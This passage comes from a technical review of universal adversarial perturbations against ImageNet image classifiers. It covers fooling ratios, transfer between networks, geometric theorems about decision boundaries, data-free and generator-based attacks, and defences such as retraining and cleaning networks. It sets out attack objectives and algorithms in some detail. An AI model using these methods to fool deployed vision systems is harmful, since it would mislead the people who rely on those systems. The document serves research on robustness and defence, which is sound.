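For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images changed the predicted labels of more than 30% of the validation images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half of them had no image in the sample. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, reports that changing 50% of the labels takes around 2,000 images. A pattern computed from the full sample of 10,000 changed 78.9%.

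The ratio keeps rising as the sample grows, but the attacker can do considerable damage without seeing most of the classes. The 30% also reflects the limits of the method, since the attack by Zhang, Xu and colleagues beat the strongest earlier one by an average of 12 percentage points in the same 500-image setting.

### Transfer to other networks

An attacker may not have access to the network that will process the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tested each pattern made under the pixel cap on images given to the other five networks. In the table, each row is the network they computed the pattern for, and each column is the network they tested it on.

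| Made for | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-F | 71.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
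| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

On average, a pattern changed 84% of the labels on the network it was made for and 52% on the other networks. Patterns transferred best between networks of similar design, changing 72 to 74% of labels between VGG-F and CaffeNet and about 73% between VGG-16 and VGG-19. Transfer was not symmetrical, since the VGG-16 pattern changed 63.4% of ResNet-152's labels while the ResNet-152 pattern changed only 47.0% of VGG-16's. An attacker who didn't know the target network would have done best with a pattern from VGG-16 or VGG-19, because each changed more than half of the labels on every other network.

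All six networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the experiment can't show whether the shared weakness comes from the data or from the way such networks learn.

*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) later replicated the attack and found weaker transfer between networks. Its ResNet-152 classified 79% of clean validation images correctly. Accuracy fell to 72% with a pattern made for CaffeNet, 62.6% with one made for VGG-16, and 27% with one made for ResNet-152 itself.

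Either the patterns or the copies of ResNet-152 must have differed between this study and the one behind the original table. If the VGG-16 pattern changes 63.4% of the labels, 36.6% stay the same. For 62.6% of the images to be classified correctly afterwards, at least 26% of all images would have to go from wrong to right, but the network was wrong on only 21% without the pattern. How well a pattern transfers evidently depends on more than the names of the two networks, so the values in the table are better read as examples than as fixed values for each pair.

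### Many patterns for one network

The pattern depends on the order in which the loop visits the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample five times, computed a pattern for GoogLeNet each time, and compared the patterns by their normalised inner product, which is 1 for two patterns that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. No pair exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. The five patterns have similar textures, but their directions in image space have little in common.

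Akhtar and colleagues computed 50 patterns for each of CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet, half under each cap. Every pattern had a fooling ratio of at least 80%, and they kept the inner product between any two of the same type below 0.15. They considered it computationally infeasible to produce more than about 100 this way, so they made further patterns by blending existing ones in random proportions. The blends fooled the networks somewhat less often, but still at rates the researchers judged acceptable. A standard network thus has many harmful directions, and each run of the loop finds one of them.

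### The labels that images end up with

The method does not target a particular wrong label. To see which labels the images received, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with a point for each label and an arrow from label $i$ to label $j$ if most images of class $i$ received label $j$ when the pattern was added. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most of the arrows led to one label, which they called a dominant label.

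A linear classifier could behave similarly, because a fixed pattern favours the same few classes on every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead proposed that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space and are therefore easy targets.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested this hypothesis on VGG-16 in their paper on attacks without training data. Their universal pattern had a fooling ratio of 97.4%, and with it added, the network labelled 90.1% of validation images "brain coral". If the region for brain coral were that large, random noise should also move many images into it. They added noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the labels, but only 0.1% of the images were labelled brain coral, no more than an average class would receive by chance. When they computed patterns from images of a single class, the dominant label also changed with the class they chose, which the size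 of a fixed region can't explain.

The test assumes that the share of images a label attracts is proportional to the size of its region, which isn't part of the original hypothesis. A region could be small overall and still lie close to most photographs in one direction. The test does rule out the simple version, in which a region's size alone determines how many images its label attracts.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the explanation that the pattern, though much fainter than the photograph, largely determines the output. When they gave VGG-16 the pattern alone, as if it were an image, its scores for the 1,000 classes closely matched its average scores for the perturbed photographs. *FG-UAP (2022)*, which describes a later attack, confirms the match on several networks. In each, the most frequent label for perturbed images was the one the network gave the pattern alone. Vadillo, Santana and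 Lozano made the effect the main subject of *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) because earlier work had reported it without a proven justification.

Images that already carry a dominant label usually keep it, so they don't count as fooled. With 1,000 classes, these images are too few to change the fooling ratio much.

### An attempted repair

All six networks were trained only on clean images, so the fooling ratios alone can't show that this kind of training is responsible. In one experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal patterns for VGG-F and then trained the network for five more passes over the data. During these passes, each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten patterns, chosen at random.

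The researchers didn't always add the patterns at full strength. For each image, they used the smallest multiple of the pattern that changed the label, which made the network less likely to overfit to the ten patterns. They then reran the attack from the beginning on the retrained network, which is the fair test because a real attacker could do the same.

The new pattern had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then computed ten more patterns for the retrained network and trained it for another five passes, after which the ratio was 80.0%. According to the poster, the ratio was 79% after a third round. The retrained network made slightly more errors on clean images.

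The poster's explanation is that universal perturbations are diverse. As a rough calculation, suppose that training made the network completely insensitive to ten patterns at right angles to one another. A new pattern whose inner product with each of them is 0.1 would keep $\sqrt{1 - 10 \times 0.01}$, or about 95%, of its length outside the protected directions, so it would lose almost none of its effect. Training on ten new patterns at a time doesn't help much if there are many more, particularly if the network loses some of its resistance to the first ten while it learns the next.

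Mummadi and colleagues offer a related explanation: the ten patterns stay fixed while the weights change, so the network probably overfits to them, learning to ignore those ten in particular. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new attack for every batch, so the attack adapts as the network changes. Computing a full universal pattern for every batch would have been far too slow with the 2016 method. A compromise is to keep one pattern and update it a little at each step, but *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches (2021)*, which studied patterns confined to a small patch of the image, found that such a pattern is neither strong nor varied enough to protect against all the others.

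The same problem affects defences that clean the input and leave the classifier unchanged. Akhtar and colleagues trained a second network to remove universal patterns from images, using 20 real patterns and 230 blends. They tested it on a mixture of clean images and images altered with five patterns that weren't used in training. Together with a detector that decided which images needed cleaning, the network restored CaffeNet to 95.2% of its normal accuracy under the pixel cap. But the training and test patterns both came from an attack on the undefended classifier. When Borkar and colleagues attacked the classifier and the cleaning network together, they found a pattern with a fooling ratio of 87%.

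Their own defence did better. They inserted small trainable units into the classifier to repair the internal signals that universal patterns disturb most. They trained these units on 2,000 blends of 25 patterns and then on further patterns computed against the defended network. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence reached only 42% on CaffeNet, even after 600 passes. So patterns computed in advance can help, but a good result against a fixed set of them doesn't show that a network resists an attacker who computes new ones against it.

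### Correct labels and smaller patterns

The original study reported fooling ratios but not accuracy. Borkar and colleagues later measured accuracy for five of the six networks, using their own patterns with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under its own universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% |
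| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 79% | 27.0% |

Every network lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy, so most of the changed labels had been correct. The amount of computation also matters. When Shafahi and colleagues ran the original code with 5,000 sample images and stopped it after ten passes, accuracy fell to 40.7% for GoogLeNet and 36.0% for VGG-16.

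Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their method looks for a pattern within a given length limit, not the smallest pattern that works. Their closest evidence on the smallest size is a curve for CaffeNet that gives the fooling ratio at many lengths, but they obtained the shorter patterns by scaling down one computed for a length of 2,000. A search at a shorter length might find a pattern that fools the network more often, so the curve shows only that some pattern of each length reaches at least the plotted fooling ratio.

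## 2017 to 2018: explanations from the shape of decision boundaries

A universal perturbation of length 2,000 changed most of CaffeNet's labels, while random noise would have needed a length of about 20,000 to do the same. The group that discovered universal perturbations looked for the reason in the decision boundaries near different photographs. Its early explanation was that these boundaries face similar directions, but by 2017 it considered it more important that they bend in the same directions.

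### What unrelated boundaries would cost

Suppose that the boundary near each image is flat and lies at distance $D$. Let $n_i$ be the normal for image $i$, an arrow of length 1 that points from the image straight at its boundary. A pattern $v$ carries the image across if $v \cdot n_i \ge D$. In 150,528 dimensions, randomly chosen normals are almost exactly at right angles to one another. The shortest pattern that moves $k$ such images across their boundaries is the sum of the $k$ separate pushes, and its length is

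$$\|D\,n_1 + \dots + D\,n_k\|_2 = D\sqrt{k}.$$

The estimate of 20,000 for noise implies a typical distance to the decision boundary of 20,000/√150,528, or about 52. A pattern of length 2,000 could therefore fool the classifier on about 1,500 chosen images even if their boundaries were unrelated, but it would do no better than random noise on any other image. The real pattern worked as well on new photographs as on the sample used to compute it, so the boundaries must be related.

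### The normals of CaffeNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the relation directly. The smallest perturbation $r(x)$ that changes an image's label meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the normal. They computed it for many validation images, scaled each result to length 1 and made these vectors the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\ \frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\ \cdots\ \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\ \right].$$

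The singular values of $N$ show how widely the normals spread. The first singular vector is the direction in which the normals have the largest total squared component, and the first singular value is the square root of that total. Each later vector and value are defined in the same way, using only directions at right angles to all the earlier vectors. For a linear classifier with two classes, only one singular value is above zero, because all the normals lie along one line. For random unit vectors, the values fall slowly because no direction is favoured. CaffeNet's values fell quickly, so its normals lie mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

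If so, even a random pattern built only from those directions should work well. The researchers drew one from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and tested it on images they hadn't used to compute the vectors.

| Pattern of length 2,000 | Fooling ratio on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the whole image space | 10% |
| Random direction in the span of the top 100 singular vectors | 38% |
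| Pattern from the 2016 search | 85% |

A rough calculation shows that flat boundaries could produce a figure like 38%. If every normal lay entirely within the 100 dimensions, a random pattern would have a component of about 2,000/√100 = 200 along each normal, almost four times the distance of 52. The pattern would point away from the boundary for half of the images and have too small a component to cross it for some others, so it would fool about 40%. The close match is partly luck, because real distances vary and the normals lie only partly in the subspace.

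Shared normals also explain why a pattern computed from 500 photographs works on classes missing from the sample, since the photographs are needed only to find the directions the normals have in common.

The same researchers later explained the gap between 38% and 85% differently. In 2016 they attributed it to having searched for the most damaging direction in one case and picked a direction at random in the other. In *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, Moosavi Dezfooli (2019) took it as a sign that flat boundaries can't fully explain the weakness. The gap alone doesn't support that conclusion, since an optimised direction would do more damage than a random one under either explanation.

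### A theorem for flat boundaries

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved one theorem for flat decision boundaries and another for curved ones. They published the work in 2018 as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations: a geometric perspective*. To simplify the formulas, they assumed that every image is at distance 1 from its boundary, so all lengths below are multiples of that distance.

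In the flat model, $v$ or $-v$ changes the label of $x$ whenever $|r(x) \cdot v| \ge 1$. The model needs to hold only near the images, up to the length of the pattern. Let $S$ be a subspace with $m$ dimensions, and $P_S$ the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in $S$. Suppose that almost every normal keeps at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of its length:

$$\|P_S\, r(x)\|_2 \ge 1-\eta.$$

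Then for any share $\delta$ of images that the attacker is willing to miss, there is a pattern with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\eta)}, \qquad e \approx 2.718,$$

such that $v$ or $-v$ changes the label of at least $1-\delta$ of all images.

In the proof, $v$ is a random vector of this length in $S$. Its component along a given image's normal is typically its length divided by $\sqrt{m}$, and the formula makes the length large enough that the probability of this component being too small to fool the classifier on that image is at most $\delta$. Since this is true for each image, a random $v$ fools the classifier on at least $1-\delta$ of the images on average, so at least one $v$ must fool it on at least that fraction.

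For a linear classifier with $K$ classes, every normal is parallel to the difference between two classes' weight vectors, so the normals span at most $K-1$ dimensions. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this makes the bound 12 times smaller than if the normals filled the whole image space. In deep networks, the normals spread over more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound larger. Even with only 100 dimensions, no loss of length and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is 82 distances, or more than 4,000 on ImageNet, which is more than twice as long as the real pattern.

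The theorem also concerns a direction rather than a single pattern. In the day and night example, the tint direction would count as fooling all the photographs, although shifting the tint either way fools only half of them.

### Boundaries that bend around the image

When a pattern moves an image parallel to the nearest part of the decision boundary, the image crosses the boundary if it curves around the image, but not if it is flat.

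Take the plane that contains $r(x)$ and $v$, and suppose that in this plane the image's region is a disc of radius $R$. The image is at distance 1 from the edge and therefore $R-1$ from the centre. A sideways move of length $t$ reaches the edge when $(R-1)^2 + t^2 = R^2$, which gives

$$t = \sqrt{2R-1}.$$

For $R = 50$ this is about 10, and a tighter curve makes the move shorter. This kind of bend is called positive curvature. With negative curvature, the boundary bends away from the image, and a sideways move doesn't reach it. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) frames the argument as an upper limit that positive curvature places on how far an image can be from the boundary in a given direction. If many images share the direction and the limit, a universal perturbation must exist. The paper also connects the curved directions with the evidence networks use to tell classes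 apart.

A sideways move crosses the disc's edge after the same distance whether it goes left or right. Curvature therefore removes the sign problem that limits a fixed pattern on a linear classifier with two classes.

The second theorem makes this precise. Let $F$ be the score of the nearest rival class minus the score of the image's own class, so that the label changes when $F$ rises above zero. Let $z = x + r(x)$ be the nearest boundary point, and $H_z$ the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ at that point, which records how the slopes of $F$ change from place to place. Write $u = v - r(x)$ for the step from $z$ to the perturbed image, and $\alpha_x$ for the length of the gradient of $F$ at $z$ divided by the length of $r(x)$. With constant factors absorbed into $H_z$, the model says that the label changes when

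$$u^{\mathsf T} H_z\, u + \alpha_x\, r(x)\cdot u \ \ge\ 0.$$

The theorem requires a subspace $S$ of $m$ dimensions in which most directions are positively curved. For almost every image, a random direction $v$ in $S$ must satisfy the following condition with probability at least $1-\beta$: every vector $u$ in the plane of $r(x)$ and $v$ has

$$u^{\mathsf T} H_z\, u \ \ge\ \kappa\,\alpha_x\,\|u\|_2^2,$$

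where $\kappa$ is a positive number that sets the minimum curvature. Then one pattern, with a fixed sign, changes the label of at least $1-\delta-\beta$ of all images, and its length is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

The term $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ corresponds to the sideways move in the disc. The other term accounts for patterns that point partly away from the nearest boundary, and it shrinks as the subspace's dimension increases. The theorem makes no assumptions about the normals.

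The theorem for curved boundaries improves on the flat theorem only when the curvature is strong enough. With $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.2$, an invented value of $\kappa = 0.01$ gives a length of about 31, compared with 82 for flat boundaries. With $\kappa = 0.001$ the length is about 246, which is worse.

### Random patterns from the curved directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace using LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. They found the nearest boundary points for 100 training images, averaged the second-derivative matrices there, and kept the directions with the largest positive average curvature. They then measured curvature near 1,000 validation images. The average curvature over random directions within the subspace was clearly positive as long as the subspace was small.

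A positive average at the nearest boundary point makes the theorem's condition plausible but does not establish it. The condition must hold for almost every image, include the direction towards the boundary, and describe the boundary out to the length of the pattern.

The theorem also predicts that random patterns from this subspace will be universal perturbations, which is easier to test. Such patterns fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images at a fifth of the length random noise would need. The 2016 search did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random patterns from the subspace of normals reached a fooling rate of at most 65%, according to Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis.

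On ImageNet, Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis work was limited to 200 photographs and the single most curved direction, because the matrix of second derivatives is so large. A pattern of length 2,000 in that direction had a fooling ratio of 67.2% on CaffeNet. Moosavi Dezfooli compares this with the 38% from the normals, but the comparison favours curvature because it sets the most curved direction against a random one from 100 directions of normals. The LeNet experiment is fairer because it used random patterns from both subspaces.

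The patterns found by the 2016 search provide independent support, because the search does not use curvature. Slices through the boundaries of CaffeNet and LeNet showed strong positive curvature along these patterns, while slices in random directions were almost flat. The thesis shows the same contrast for ResNet-152 on ImageNet and the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

A subspace of harmful directions would also explain why universal patterns are so varied, and may explain why they transfer between networks. LeNet and Network in Network shared some of their curved directions, and in most of the slices shown for VGG-16, the boundary was positively curved along a direction computed for CaffeNet.

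### Flat almost everywhere

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundary in every direction near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For both LeNet and Network in Network, the curvature was close to zero in the great majority of directions and substantial in a few. A random slice almost always misses those few, which reconciles the results above with the nearly straight boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues had seen in such slices. Negative curvature was more common than positive, so the positively curved directions, which matter for universal perturbations, are a minority even among the curved ones.

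The study then projected several kinds of vector onto the 200 most curved directions, out of 3,072, that different images share. The projection kept about 0.25 of the full length for a random vector, only about 0.1 for the difference between two images, and 0.64 on LeNet and 0.60 on Network in Network for the smallest per-image perturbations. Noise confined to the 200 directions also caused far more errors on LeNet than noise at right angles to them.

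The smallest perturbations point along the normals, so 0.64 means that about 40% of the normals' squared length lies in 6.5% of the dimensions, the same ones in which the boundary bends. The two explanations therefore overlap. A random pattern from the curved subspace also has unusually large components along many images' normals, and would fool the classifier on some of those images even if their boundaries were flat. The 85% on LeNet shows that patterns from the subspace are effective, but not that curvature is the only reason.

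### Patterns from the hidden layers

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) built universal patterns from a network's hidden layers, the intermediate steps between the image and the final scores. They chose one layer and looked for the pattern that disturbs its output most. This method does not use the decision boundary.

Let $f_i(x)$ be the output of layer $i$. Its Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of slopes that gives, for each pixel value, how fast every number in that output changes. For a small pattern,

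$$f_i(x+v) - f_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,v.$$

The attack takes a small batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_b$ and solves

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{j=1}^{b} \|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty = 10.$$

The constraint sets the largest change to any pixel value at 10. The number $q$ determines how the changes in the layer's output add up, and a larger $q$ gives more weight to the biggest changes. Stacking the Jacobians of all the images vertically turns the sum into a single matrix problem. Its solution is a generalised singular vector, which becomes an ordinary singular vector if both the constraint and the objective use Euclidean length.

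For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix $J$ would take about 30 terabytes to store. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoided storing it by using the power method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. Each round multiplies the current pattern by $J$, raises the absolute value of each entry to the power $q-1$ while keeping its sign, multiplies by the transpose of $J$, and sets each pixel change to +10 or −10 according to the sign of the result.

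They used the same 64 images for every pattern, set $q$ to 10, and tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table covers four layers in each network.

| Network | Most effective layer | Fooling ratio | Other three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | second pooling layer | 52% | 39–50% |
| VGG-19 | second pooling layer | 60% | 33–52% |
| ResNet50 | first convolution | 44% | 34–35% |

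A pattern generated from 16 images fooled VGG-19 on 56% of photographs, and with $q = 5$ the fooling ratio levelled off at about 63%. Generating a pattern from 32 images took roughly a minute. The 2016 code took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached a ratio of only about 20%. With its full sample of 10,000 images, however, the older method had fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of photographs, so the new method used less data and time but produced a weaker pattern. A successor, *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), limits how many pixels the pattern may change.

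The most effective layers were close to the input, and the patterns looked like networks of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the patterns work by drowning out the edges that early layers detect. This would also explain why the VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, in both cases more than the network's own pattern did.

A large disturbance in a layer doesn't guarantee a wrong label, though. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times that of the second pooling layer, but the pattern built from it was slightly less effective at fooling the network. The singular values roughly agreed with the fooling ratios only when Khrulkov and Oseledets compared whole networks.

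The hidden-layer method is closely related mathematically to the normals matrix. Replacing the layer's output with the gap between two classes' scores reduces each Jacobian to a single gradient, which is parallel to the normal at the boundary. Both methods therefore search for directions to which the network responds on many images. The hidden-layer method shows that many images share such directions well before the network computes its scores.

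### Linearity against curvature

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks that are too linear, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) attributed universal perturbations to the large curvature of the decision boundary. These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because a strongly nonlinear function can have a flat boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard make this point in *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (2017), noting that the boundary is only the set of points where two scores are equal.

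Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) give the best evidence for a shared linear part in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They removed the nonlinear steps from trained ImageNet networks and kept the weights, which leaves a linear classifier with one weight vector per class. For each class, they computed the pattern that most lowers the class's score relative to the average score of the other classes, with every pixel value changed by 10. These patterns fooled the original networks 34% to 52% of the time when added to images of that class, compared with 8% to 10% for random patterns. The attacker has to know each image's class, so this is an easier task than finding one pattern for all images.

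Their results for VGG-16 also show the limits of the linear account. The same method fooled the real network on 96% of images when they used that network's slopes at each image, and on 46% when they used the stripped network's slopes, which are the same for every image. Much of what makes a single image vulnerable is thus specific to that image.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, observes that how easily a classifier can be fooled on an image depends on the image's distance from the decision boundary, not on the boundary's shape. This holds when an attacker can aim at the boundary point nearest each image. A universal pattern can't do that for every image, so the shape matters. The evidence suggests that shared normals make some patterns far better than noise at fooling the classifier, and that shared curvature makes them better still, but no experiment in these studies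 varied one while holding the other fixed.

### What training has to do with it

Both theorems are about a network that is already trained. Universal perturbations exist if the normals to its decision boundaries share a small subspace, or if the boundaries bend the same way. Neither theorem involves the loss, the training images or the training algorithm. Fawzi and colleagues write that training LeNet to separate the classes taught it to curve its boundary along the shared directions, but they don't derive this from the training objective.

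Gupta and colleagues compared training methods on MNIST. In a network trained the standard way, random patterns from the top five singular vectors of the per-image perturbations had a fooling ratio of 36%. After adversarial training the figure was 1.7%. Part of the drop may reflect a greater distance between the images and the boundary. But the singular values also fell more slowly, which distance alone wouldn't cause, so adversarial training seems to have made the harmful directions less alike. Gupta and colleagues also fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries between pairs of digits. The fit was good for 38 of 81 boundaries in the standard network and for none in the adversarially trained one, which counts against the view that curved boundaries are the main source of weakness.

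In a 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues use an invented data set to illustrate why clean training might produce a weak network. The data set works like the day and night photographs. Its two classes differ plainly in the direction of a stripe and imperceptibly in brightness, and a linear classifier can reach zero error using brightness alone. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that deep networks may rely on similar shortcuts in real photographs, but they do not prove that training causes this.

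## 2017 to 2018: universal perturbations found with few or no training images

Khrulkov and Oseledets needed only 64 photographs to find a universal perturbation. If the photographs only help locate a weakness the network already has, an attacker with the trained network but none of its training images should still be able to find a universal perturbation.

### Exciting every layer at once

In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) fed the network the pattern alone, as if it were an image, and adjusted the pattern to make the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. These layers detect features such as edges and textures, which the later layers use to choose the label. The idea was that a pattern that activates many detectors at once would mask their response to the actual photograph.

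Let $\bar a_i(v)$ be the average output of layer $i$ when the input is $v$, measured after the step that sets negative values to zero. The attack solves

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le 10}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \bar a_i(v),$$

where $K$ is the number of layers. The formula contains neither an image nor a label. Without the logarithm, the search could raise the total by working only on the layers that already respond strongly. Suppose that one layer has an average output of 10 and another of 0.1. Raising the first to 11 adds 0.10 to the sum of logarithms, while raising the second to 0.2 adds 0.69. The search therefore has a reason to excite every layer. It took one to two minutes per network, compared with one to four hours for the 2016 code.

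A year later, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the average with the Euclidean length of each layer's output $a_i$ and added a background $d$:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le 10}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \|a_i(d+v)\|_2.$$

In the first version, $d$ is zero, so the network again receives only the pattern. In the second, $d$ is random noise with roughly the same average and range of pixel values as real photographs. The noise prepares the pattern to work when it is added to a real image, which is much stronger than the pattern. In the third, $d$ is a real training photograph, still without its label.

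The table gives fooling ratios on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at a budget of 10. The last column repeats the 2016 results for comparison.

| Network | Random pattern | Fast Feature Fool | 2018, pattern alone | 2018, noise | 2018, photographs | 2016 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
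| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 47.1% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 43.6% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | no figure | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

The three 2018 versions share one objective, so the differences between their results measure what the background contributes. The average over the six networks was 58% for the pattern alone, 69% with noise and 81% with photographs. The drop from lacking photographs was small for the two eight-layer networks and largest for ResNet-152, the deepest.

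A pattern tuned on its own would not necessarily work when added to a photograph. If the layers were linear, the pattern would change their output by the same amount on every image. Mopuri and colleagues checked this on VGG-16 and found that the change was strongly correlated with the response to the pattern alone, though not equal to it. The response to a pattern is therefore partly shared between photographs.

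The objective doesn't involve classes either, and perturbations computed with it also reduced the accuracy of a network that estimates distances from a single photograph. A pattern computed from noise lowered the share of pixels with an accurate estimate from 82.9% to 46.0%. The weakness must therefore lie at least partly in the features such networks learn, before any step that turns them into a label.

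Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, independently tested Fast Feature Fool, the first data-free method. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 41% of images for VGG-19, close to the original figure, and on 37% for ResNet-152. On three CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded on 20% to 37% of images, compared with 57% to 76% for the 2016 attack, which uses images to find the perturbation.

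### Networks that produce patterns

The other new approach of 2017 still used photographs but replaced the search for one pattern with a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into patterns. During training, the algorithm adds the generator's patterns to photographs, passes the results through the classifier and adjusts the generator's weights so that the classifier errs more often. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

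Hayes and Danezis built one such generator. At about the same time, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) built another in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, and Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) built a third in *NAG*. On VGG-19, at a budget of 10, the three generators had success rates of 84.6%, 80.1% and 83.8% respectively, a little higher than the 77.8% for the original 2016 pattern.

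NAG gives the most information about how many patterns there are, because its training rewards variety as well as errors. The first part of its loss is $-\log(1-q_c)$, where $q_c$ is the probability the classifier assigns to its original label after the pattern is added to the image. This part falls as $q_c$ falls. The second part compares the classifier's outputs for the same photograph under two different patterns and rewards the generator for making them differ.

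Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator for each of seven ImageNet networks, using 10,000 photographs. They then drew 100 patterns from each generator and tested them on the 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Average fooling ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 1.6 |
| VGG-F | 94.1% | 1.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4% | 1.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 2.7 |
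| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 2.5 |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% | 2.8 |

With a spread this small, nearly every pattern must have worked about as well as the average one. The effective patterns are also connected. When the researchers moved in small steps from one random input to another, the pattern changed gradually and the fooling ratio stayed high throughout. Another generator, trained against all seven networks at once, produced patterns that fooled them 80% of the time on average.

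Hayes and Danezis couldn't obtain the NAG code at the time and failed to reproduce its results. Their own generator supports the finding on CIFAR-10, where its success rate was almost as high when it produced many patterns as when it produced one. On ResNet-101, for example, the rates were 85.1% for many patterns and 85.9% for one.

### Counting the patterns

A generator can output endlessly many patterns, but they may be variations of a few basic ones. NAG's input is a list of ten numbers, so its patterns lie on a surface of at most ten dimensions in a 150,528-dimensional image space. None of the three studies reported the angles between patterns. Hayes and Danezis used a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, and found values of up to 0.8 between patterns from one generator. The nearly perpendicular patterns from the 2016 search remain better evidence of the number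 of separate directions.

NAG patterns produced a wider variety of wrong labels than the 2016 attack. On VGG-F, 257 classes accounted for 95% of predictions with NAG patterns added, compared with 173 for the 2016 attack. On ResNet-50, giving the variety term ten times its usual weight raised the number of classes from 315 to 348 but lowered the fooling ratio from 86.6% to 76.3%.

Attacks that aim at a chosen label give a firmer lower limit on the number of harmful patterns, because the same pattern can't send most images to both "soccer ball" and "finch". Poursaeed and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes at random and trained a generator for each. At a budget of 10, the patterns sent an average of 52% of validation images to the intended class on Inception-v3. Hayes and Danezis chose three other classes and reached 45% to 73% on three networks. If randomly chosen targets work this often,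 a standard ImageNet network probably has hundreds of distinct harmful patterns, with at least one for most of its 1,000 classes.

Hayes and Danezis tested retraining as a defence against universal perturbations. They trained a generator to produce perturbations that fool a CIFAR-10 network, retrained the network on them, then trained a new generator against the retrained network, repeating this for 20 rounds. Each time, the retrained network correctly classified nearly all images with the old perturbations, but the next generator produced new ones that fooled it. The attack's success fell by only a quarter between the first round and the last.

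Akhtar and colleagues trained their cleaning network on patterns from the 2016 search, and it also worked less well on a pattern from another search. Mopuri and colleagues reported that, on GoogLeNet, the network cut the fooling ratio of a 2016-search pattern from 78.5% to 21.4%, but that of their own noise-based pattern only from 71.4% to 46.6%. The two searches evidently find different kinds of pattern.

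### When the photographs are few or of the wrong kind

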